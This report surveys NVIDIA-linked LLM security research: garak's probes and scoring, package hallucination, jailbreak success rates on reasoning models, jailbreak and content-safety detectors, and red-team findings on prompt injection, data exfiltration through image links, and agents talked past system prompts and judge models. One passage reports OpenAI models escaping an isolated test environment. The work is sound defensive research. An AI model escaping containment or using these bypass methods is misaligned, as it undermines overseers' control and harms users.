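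Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Once a set of prompts is public, developers can train their models to handle it, and the prompts may end up in training data by accident. Scores then rise even though the models may be no safer against new attacks. Derczynski and colleagues compare this to the decline of MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits that Galinkin had used in his thesis. MNIST declined as a benchmark after researchers spent years tuning their methods to it.

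Derczynski and colleagues argue, third, that what counts as a failure depends on the context. A violent scene may be acceptable from a tool for novelists but not from a homework helper. They even write that a model with no policy has no failure mode. On this view, garak's results can help an organisation write its policy, but cannot show by themselves whether a model is secure.

The argument fits some parts of garak better than others. Many probes send prepared prompts based on published attacks, and these prompts can become outdated, as any benchmark can. The adaptive probes are closer to exploration. One of them, atkgen, uses a small language model to converse with the target and steer it towards toxic language. Its developers trained this model on conversations in which human testers had succeeded in doing this, and it can also learn from successful attacks in earlier garak scans.

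In a trial on seven models, atkgen got toxic replies from all of them, at rates from 1.0 percent for GPT-3.5 to 26.7 percent for OPT 6.7B. The newer GPT-4 had a higher rate than GPT-3.5, 2.9 percent, but each model gave at most about 100 replies, so the difference is only one or two replies.

### What the scores can support

Because garak's tests change, its scores are hard to compare over time. A model's score may fall because the model got worse, someone added a stronger attack, or a detector changed. garak's contributor guide describes the project as comfortable with "moving targets".

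The default number of replies per prompt has also changed, from ten in NVIDIA's December 2024 instructions for garak to five now. If each reply independently had a 10 percent chance of being a hit, a prompt would succeed at least once in 65 percent of ten-reply tests but only 41 percent of five-reply tests. The meaning of the Z-scores similarly changes whenever the maintainers update the reference models, but without updates, new models would look good merely by beating old ones.

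Scores from different probes are not comparable, even within one scan. One probe may use a crude attack and another a sophisticated one, so a score of 20 percent on the first could be more worrying than 40 percent on the second. garak's *FAQ* gives an answer beginning with "No" to the question of whether the results have scientific validity.

Detectors also make mistakes, and garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* gives two measures of them. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Suppose the detector in the chatbot example has a precision of 80 percent and a recall of 60 percent. Of its 30 hits, 24 are real, and it has missed another 16. That makes 40 real failures, so the true attack success rate is 20 percent rather than the measured 15 percent.

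The documentation grades detectors by their F1 score, which combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This detector scores 0.69, which falls in the "good" tier even though it misses two failures in five. One keyword detector checks for a marker that a model often prints when it adopts the persona of a "do anything now" (DAN) jailbreak, so a model that complies without printing the marker passes the test.

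garak prints a confidence interval beside the attack success rate and adjusts the interval for detector errors when the detector's error rates are available. The maintainers have not measured these rates for every detector. Without them, garak calculates the interval as if the detector made no errors, so a narrow interval can be falsely reassuring.

### garak in 2026

Version 0.17.0 came out in September 2026, and the latest version in early December was 0.18.0. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, garak has more than 190 probes. It can now test a whole application, including its guardrails and other tools, and has probes for AI agents, images and audio. In 2024 it tested only in English and mainly examined how easily a model could be made to misbehave. The confidence intervals are also a recent addition, introduced in version 0.14.1, according to AppSec Santa, a site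 that reviews security tools.

More sources have recommended garak than have independently evaluated it. Jonathan Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research compared it with other open-source scanners in 2024 and described it as the leading one. They also found that the scanners did not reliably recognise whether an attack had succeeded, a problem garak's developers acknowledge in their own detectors.

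### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers usually import some of their code as packages, ready-made pieces that anyone can publish in a public registry. A language model that writes code sometimes imports a package that does not exist. In what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker asks a model for code, notes the name of a package it invented and publishes malicious software under that name. The next programmer who follows the model's advice to use that package will install the malicious software.

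In *Importing Phantoms*, Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) used garak to measure how often this could happen. They combined seven ways of asking for code with 13 programming tasks to make 91 prompts. Eleven models each answered every prompt five times in each of three programming languages, giving 455 replies per model and language. A package counted as invented if it was missing from the language's main registry or had appeared there only after the model's training data ended. The table gives the percentage of replies with at least one invented package.

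| Model | Parameters (billions) | JavaScript | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Llama-3.1 | 70 | 0.22 | 4.84 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | about 200 (estimate) | 1.76 | 3.52 | 10.99 |
| Dracarys | 70 | 20.44 | 2.42 | 15.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 11.43 | 5.49 | 28.79 |
| Mamba-Codestral | 7 | 14.95 | 33.85 | 14.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 24.40 | 25.93 | 18.02 |
| Minitron-Mistral | 8 | 10.77 | 33.41 | 24.62 |
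| StarCoder2 | 15 | 14.51 | 27.03 | 31.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 | 15.16 | 38.02 | 43.08 |
| CodeGemma | 7 | 23.74 | 33.85 | 42.20 |
| Granite-3.0 | 8 | 24.62 | 46.15 | 42.86 |
| **Average** | | **14.73** | **23.14** | **24.74** |

Every model invented packages in every language, although the lowest rate, 0.22 percent, is a single reply out of 455. The requests were deliberately awkward. Some involved obscure hardware or products that do not exist, and a model that accepts a false premise is more likely to invent a package. Ordinary programming questions might produce lower rates.

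JavaScript's lower average may partly reflect the size of its registry, npm, which had about 3.4 million packages, compared with 605,000 for Python and 170,000 for Rust. A name that a model makes up is therefore more likely to exist there already, and the study counts such a name as correct if the package is old enough. The programmer still gets a package that matches the invented name only by chance and could be malicious, so the lower rate does not necessarily mean that JavaScript is safer.

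Krishna and colleagues found that larger models tended to invent fewer packages, with a correlation of −0.54 between size and rate. The reported p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence, because it matches a sample of 33, which treats each model's results in three languages as independent. There were also exceptions to the trend. Llama-3.1-8B invented packages less often than the 70-billion-parameter version in both JavaScript and Python. Nemotron-Llama-3.1 and Dracarys both derive from the larger Llama model, yet the average rates of the three were 1.76, 12.75 and 22.78 percent. Later training evidently made a large difference among models of the same size.

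Models that scored well on HumanEval, a test of whether generated code works, tended to invent fewer packages. The correlation was −0.79 across the ten models with scores. On MBPP, another coding test, it was only −0.29, so a good coding score does not reliably predict fewer invented packages.

Models built for coding did worse on average than general-purpose ones, with 30 percent in Python compared with 15 percent. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers removed GPT-4o, and they concluded that there was probably no meaningful difference. However, with only ten models left, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

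Krishna and colleagues propose checking each suggested package against a list of those published before the model's training data ended. This would catch a malicious package that an attacker registered later under a name the model invented, but it would also flag legitimate new packages and miss older malicious ones.

### Attacks on reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. These steps could help a model detect a harmful request, or give an attacker more opportunities to manipulate it. In *Weakest Link in the Chain*, Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025) tested three reasoning models and compared each with a similar model not trained to reason this way.

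They used 35 garak probes of seven types, sampling each probe three times per model. DAN prompts instruct the model to play a character with no rules. The malware probes test whether the model will write malicious code, and the cross-site scripting probes test whether it will produce web code that could steal data from a user's browser. ANSI escape codes are control sequences that can hijack a terminal window. A suffix attack adds text to the end of a request, and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) automatically develops a jailbreak over several steps.

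The table gives attack success rates in percent, with the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

| Attack (number of probes) | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Llama 3.3 → Nemotron Super | Qwen2.5-Coder → QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (17) | 26.0 → 26.2 | 59.6 → 65.9 | 26.1 → 31.3 |
| Prompt injection (6) | 52.0 → 52.6 | 82.0 → 68.0 | 68.1 → 54.1 |
| Malware (4) | 89.5 → 64.2 | 75.1 → 70.6 | 88.6 → 61.7 |
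| Cross-site scripting (4) | 37.2 → 0.0 | 50.0 → 1.1 | 13.3 → 10.0 |
| ANSI escape codes (2) | 59.2 → 55.2 | 33.7 → 42.3 | 55.4 → 62.1 |
| Suffix (1) | 0.0 → 47.4 | 23.1 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 42.3 |
| TAP (1) | 3.7 → 81.5 | 48.1 → 25.9 | 40.7 → 81.5 |
| **All probes** | **39.1 → 34.9** | **58.6 → 53.5** | **38.8 → 39.1** |

Across all probes, attacks succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against reasoning models and 45.5 percent against the others. Krishna and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are slightly more robust on average, but that result depends on how many probes of each type the study included. Almost half of the probes are DAN prompts. If each of the seven types counts equally, the averages become 45.1 percent for reasoning models and 44.4 percent for the others, and the advantage disappears.

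The results for particular attacks are more informative. All three reasoning models resisted malware requests and cross-site scripting better than their counterparts did, though they still produced malware about two-thirds of the time. TAP and the suffix attack succeeded far more often against DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ than against their counterparts, while Nemotron Super resisted both better than Llama did. Each of these two categories used a single probe, and the TAP percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 27, which suggests a small sample. The difference between 1 success in 27 and 22 in 27 is still too large to be chance, but it may not extend to other automated jailbreaks.

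The study cannot show that reasoning itself caused the differences. Nemotron Super has 49 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion, and NVIDIA gave it further training. In the third pair, the ordinary model is specialized for coding. The closest match is between DeepSeek's two models, which are the same size. Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may be vulnerable to suffixes because they try to interpret everything in the prompt, but they did not test this explanation. All six models came out between September 2024 and March 2025, so the results describe an early generation of reasoning models.

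## NVIDIA: guardrails and advice on securing AI systems

A garak scan looks for weaknesses before a company releases a model, whereas guardrails have to stop attacks once people are using it. Galinkin has worked on several of NVIDIA's guardrails and co-written advice on securing the software around a model.

### Where a guardrail sits

In a simple chatbot, the user's message goes straight to the model and the reply goes straight back. A guardrail checks the message, the reply, or both. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers choose and combine these checks, known as rails.

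According to the documentation for NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, an input rail runs before a message reaches the model, and might check for a jailbreak or mask an e-mail address. An output rail runs after the model writes its reply, and might check the facts or send the text to a moderation service. Other rails sit between the model and its tools and, according to the survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), can prevent the model from running malicious code or calling outside programs in unsafe ways.

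*NeMo Guardrails* (2023), the paper on the toolkit, presents rails as a supplement to a model's own safety training. Developers can use the same rails with different models, but the paper recommends testing them thoroughly before deployment.

Galinkin first contributed to the toolkit in version 0.8.0, according to NVIDIA's *Releases*, with code that detects jailbreaks by heuristics, or rules of thumb. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes two of these. Both use perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For N tokens (words or pieces of words) with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_N,

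perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose scores low and random characters score high.

One heuristic measures perplexity at the start and end of a prompt, where automated attacks often add near-random characters. The other divides the prompt's length by its perplexity, which gives a high score to long, fluent prompts such as the DAN jailbreaks. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* recommends the heuristics as a faster and cheaper alternative to having a language model check every message. However, they can flag harmless text, such as a pasted contract, which is also long and fluent.

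### Detecting jailbreaks from embeddings

Perplexity has little to do with what a prompt means. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, built a detector that takes meaning into account. An embedding model first turns the prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, and similar texts get similar vectors. A classifier then uses the vector to label the prompt as a jailbreak or not.

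Galinkin and Martin Sablotny, a colleague at NVIDIA, collected 17,085 prompts, of which 1,580 were jailbreaks. Most came from a set of prompts people shared online, and 126 came from automated attacks in garak. The researchers trained on 80 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest.

They tried four embedding models with several kinds of classifier, including a simple lookup of the most similar known prompts. As in Galinkin's thesis, random forests usually did best. The best combination used an embedding model from the company Snowflake, which produces 768 numbers per prompt, and a forest of 100 decision trees, and had an F1 score of 0.83.

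Galinkin and Sablotny then compared their detector with Meta's PromptGuard, two detectors from open-source security tools (deberta and gelectra), and GPT-3.5 Turbo instructed to look for attacks. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each detector flags (the false-positive rate) and the percentage of jailbreaks that it misses.

| Detector | Own test set | ToxicChat | JailbreakHub |
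|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (Snowflake) | 0.92 / 21.88 | 0.24 / 81.32 | 0.42 / 4.35 |
| PromptGuard | 19.72 / 12.19 | 2.04 / 18.68 | 50.66 / 4.50 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.13 / 16.88 | 33.95 / 8.79 | 72.07 / 14.56 |
| deberta | 67.45 / 4.06 | 38.60 / 2.20 | 95.96 / 0.30 |
| gelectra | 71.99 / 5.00 | 50.26 / 2.20 | 97.29 / 0.30 |

The 3.13 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably a mistake, because it does not fit the F1 score of 0.24 that the paper gives for the same test.

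Galinkin and Sablotny emphasise their result on JailbreakHub, which they call the most realistic test. Their detector's F1 score there was 0.96, more than three times PromptGuard's. However, they credit JailbreakHub and most of their training data to the same study, by Shen and colleagues, so the detector may have trained on many of the test prompts. A detector that had memorised 80 percent of the jailbreaks and missed 21.88 percent of the others would miss about 4.4 percent overall, almost exactly the rate in the table. The match could be a coincidence, but the JailbreakHub result is weak evidence of how the detector handles new attacks.

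The detector did much worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. It caught only 17 of the 91 jailbreaks, while PromptGuard caught 74.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

About 9 percent of the prompts in the detector's test set were jailbreaks, and nearly 90 percent of the prompts it flagged there were real attacks. Most services probably receive a far smaller proportion of jailbreaks, so even at the same false-positive rate of 0.92 percent, more of the flagged prompts would be false alarms.

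Let π be the share of prompts that are attacks, d the share of attacks that the detector catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flagged prompts that are real attacks is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If a company receives a million prompts a day and one in 1,000 is a jailbreak, the detector would catch 781 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and flag about 9,190 harmless prompts, based on the rates from its own test set. Only about 8 percent of its alarms would be real. PromptGuard, with a false positive rate of 19.72 percent, would flag about 197,000 harmless prompts.

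Whether 9,190 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the system responds to a flagged prompt. Refusing those prompts would annoy thousands of customers, while logging them or asking for confirmation before a risky action would disrupt them much less.

All these tests used fixed sets of prompts, but a real attacker can keep rewording a prompt until it gets through. Galinkin and Sablotny cite research in which attackers who adapted to the defences they faced broke all of them. They did not try such attacks on their own detector.

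NVIDIA nevertheless released a detector based on this work, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*. It describes the detector as a random forest "ready for commercial use" and cites the paper. Galinkin wrote the connector that lets NeMo Guardrails use NVIDIA's jailbreak detection service, according to the NVIDIA release notes for version 0.11.1.

### AEGIS and the problem of choosing a moderator

Content safety models classify whether a conversation is harmful, even when the user isn't trying to trick the model, which is what jailbreak detectors look for. In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) built several content safety models and a method for choosing between them. Shaona Ghosh was the main author and, according to the paper, Galinkin did the jailbreak evaluation.

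The team defined 13 main risk categories (such as violence, criminal planning and privacy) and nine rarer ones (such as fraud and malware). A separate label, "Needs Caution", covers ambiguous cases, so each company can decide whether to block them.

To build the dataset, the researchers took prompts from a public collection by the AI company Anthropic and had the language model Mistral write replies. Twelve annotators labelled 26,541 examples, with at least three labels for each, and agreed about 74 percent of the time. They labelled whole conversations, so a label does not show whether the user's message or the model's reply was the problem.

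The researchers used 11,000 examples to train three "experts". Two started from Llama Guard, Meta's content safety model. The defensive one treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and the permissive one treats it as safe. The third, also defensive, started from NeMo 43B, a general-purpose NVIDIA model. The table gives F1 scores before and after this training.

| Model | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | AEGIS test set |
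|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, original | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard, permissive | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard, defensive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| NeMo 43B, original | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| NeMo 43B, defensive | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

Training improved the scores in all but one case. The defensive Llama Guard got worse on OpenAI's dataset, probably because it blocked ambiguous content that OpenAI's policy allows. The new models have an advantage on the AEGIS test set because they learned the policy its labels follow.

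Since the experts are language models, an attacker can try to jailbreak them too. Galinkin's evaluation counted an attack as successful if the expert failed to report anything unsafe. Automated jailbreaks from TAP succeeded 66.67 percent of the time against the original Llama Guard and 33.33 percent after training. For NeMo 43B, the rate fell from 88.88 percent to zero. The paper mentions 30 TAP prompts, but no whole number out of 30 gives 88.88 percent, so the actual sample size was different, possibly as small as nine.

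Suffix attacks never worked on any of the models, but the researchers had optimised the suffixes against other language models. An attacker might do better with suffixes designed for the experts.

Most of the successful jailbreaks made the expert repeat a word, produce nonsense or give no answer, rather than write anything harmful. A company could stop many of them by treating any unreadable verdict as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues also noticed that attacks tended to produce a suspicious number of line breaks, but they did not test this as a warning sign.

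AEGIS chooses between the experts with an established algorithm called exponential weights:

1. Every expert starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each new prompt, AEGIS picks an expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and uses its verdict.
3. Someone gives feedback on the correct answer. This could be a company's compliance team or another model.
4. AEGIS multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−ηl), where l is the expert's loss, or error, on that prompt and η is the learning rate.

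Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and η is 0.05, the rate in the paper. If three experts have made 10, 20 and 30 mistakes after 100 prompts, their weights are 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22, so AEGIS picks the best expert about half the time. After 1,000 prompts with the same error rates, it picks that expert more than 99 percent of the time.

In theory, AEGIS's extra loss compared with always using the best expert grows no faster than √(T log K) for T prompts and K experts, so the average extra loss per prompt approaches zero as T grows. This guarantee is only relative to its experts, so if all three miss a new kind of attack, AEGIS will miss it too.

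Running every expert and checking every answer would take a lot of computing and labor, so Ghosh and colleagues suggest short periods of feedback between much longer periods in which the current best expert works alone. In their test on OpenAI's dataset, the algorithm gradually approached the best expert's performance. GPT-4 supplied the feedback, so the trial shows that AEGIS can learn to agree with GPT-4, whose judgments may differ from those of a human compliance team.

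### Later detectors

A newer detector, described in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), looks for attacks in a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. This requires access to the inside of the model, while Galinkin and Sablotny's detector needs only the text and can protect any model. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) cites Galinkin and Sablotny's paper. NVIDIA has also developed newer content safety models. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.20.0 of the toolkit added support for multilingual ones, such as Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3.

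Headline scores are a poor way to rank these systems against the 2024 ones. The random forest missed 4 percent of jailbreaks on one dataset and 81 percent on another, so a newer detector could look much better or worse just because it was tested on different data. A fair comparison would run every detector on the same prompts at the same false-positive rate.

### Controls outside the model

In October 2025, NVIDIA published *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*, which describes the three most significant weaknesses the team had found in dozens of applications. The company's author pages list it under Galinkin, Rich Harang, Joseph Lucas, Leon Derczynski and Kai Greshake.

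One risk is running code that a language model has written. An attacker who can influence the model through prompt injection may be able to run commands on the company's server. The team recommends letting the model choose from a fixed list of safe functions. If an application must run generated code, it should do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

Another weakness affects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a store of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. If the store does not preserve the documents' original permissions, employees can use the chatbot to read files they could not otherwise open. Attackers may also be able to add documents. For example, if an application reads a user's e-mail, anyone who knows the address can send a prompt injection. The team suggests letting users exclude outside e-mail and keeping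 tighter control over important documents.

The last involves links and images in the model's replies. A prompt injection can make the model put private information into an image's web address. When the user's browser loads the image, it sends that information to the attacker's server. Applications should load images only from approved sites and show the full address of a link before opening it.

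None of these fixes depends on recognising an attack, and the red team has since emphasised this principle even more. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published on 30 July 2026, reports on six months of testing AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. NVIDIA's author page for Galinkin does not list this post.

Many of the agents relied on a system prompt that told the model to avoid risky behaviour, or on a second model that judged requests. The red team routinely defeated both by giving the agent a plausible reason for a harmful request, building up to it over several messages, or hiding the harmful step inside a routine task. The team recommends restricting who can use the agent, running commands in a sandbox, blocking network connections by default and denying the agent access to passwords.

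The post gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how much protection the prompts and judges provided. Its criticism applies most directly to systems like AEGIS, whose experts are language models acting as judges. A random forest has no instructions for an attacker to override. But Galinkin and Sablotny tested their random forest on individual prompts, and it would have little to detect if an attacker spread a request over several innocent-looking messages.

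The company's approach still includes guardrails. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* distinguishes behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which determine what it can do. A detector's warning may reduce an agent's access but must never increase it. This makes detection errors less dangerous, because a jailbreak that the detector misses gives the agent no new permissions.

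Infrastructure can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the open internet, according to ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026). On 28 September, NVIDIA and partners including Microsoft, IBM and Anthropic released an agent safety platform in response to such incidents.

### Whether a model can have a CVE

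The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each software flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2022-42889 for the Java flaw that Galinkin covered at Rapid7. The non-profit MITRE maintains the list, and security teams use it to find out which of their systems need fixing.

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a September 2025 NVIDIA post by Galinkin, Harang and Lucas, argues that most flaws attributed to AI models do not belong on the CVE list. It proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

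The post's answer to both is nearly always no. A jailbreak, for example, exploits a model that is processing text as designed, and every model is open to attacks of this kind. The application should detect the attack or limit its effects. If malicious code hidden in a model file runs when a program loads the file, the flaw is in the file format or the loading software. The one likely exception is a model that an attacker has trained to misbehave when it encounters a hidden trigger. That model is a specific, identifiable artefact, so a CVE might help users avoid it.

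The post compares these problems to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an application, such as through a search box. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passes the commands on. The comparison is imperfect because programmers can reliably separate commands from data in a database query but have no equally reliable way to do so in a prompt. An application developer may therefore be unable to fix the problem completely.

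Cataloguing weaknesses that all models share may still be useful. In the garak study of reasoning models, for example, TAP succeeded far more often against DeepSeek-R1 than against DeepSeek-V3. A company choosing between them would want to know that, even if neither has a fix.

Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) lend this view some support in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*. They acknowledge that developers often cannot repair a model without expensive retraining, but still want researchers to tell providers about its flaws, because affected users can then decide whether to accept the risk. They also point out that users can usually switch models fairly easily. This is consistent with the CVE post, since a warning does not have to be a CVE, but it suggests a need for some other public record.

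Others at NVIDIA have also found gaps in the existing tools. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) that the standard severity score for software flaws is not enough for agents, because a small flaw in one component can cause serious harm elsewhere in the system. In its 2026 post on the agent stack, NVIDIA invites readers to contribute to the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposed framework for learning from AI incidents and near misses.

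### How researchers handle the flaws they find

Heather Lent of Aalborg University led a study of whether researchers who attack language technology follow the ethical norms of computer security. She and her co-authors, including Derczynski, reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024.

Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics. None reported coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the standard practice of telling the affected company about a flaw before publishing. In 36 percent of cases, readers could not get working code, which disadvantages defenders because they have less time than attackers to recreate a method. English appeared in 97 percent of the papers, and only one paper studied a language with very few digital resources, Tibetan. Other research has shown that attackers can use such languages to get around a model's safety training, so this neglect can affect everyone who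 uses the model.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers consider a project's possible harms from the start, as Galinkin had proposed in 2022 for AI development. They advise researchers to contact the affected company 60 to 90 days before publication and to say in the paper that they did so. They also say researchers should normally release their code and explain any decision to withhold it. Finally, they want more work on neglected languages, with the consent of the communities that speak them.

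The finding on disclosure may overstate the problem. Some researchers may have contacted a company without mentioning it, and many of the papers attacked older, freely available models that may no longer have a maintainer. The survey's search terms included "backdoor" and "inversion" but not "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", so it probably missed much of the research closest to Galinkin's own.
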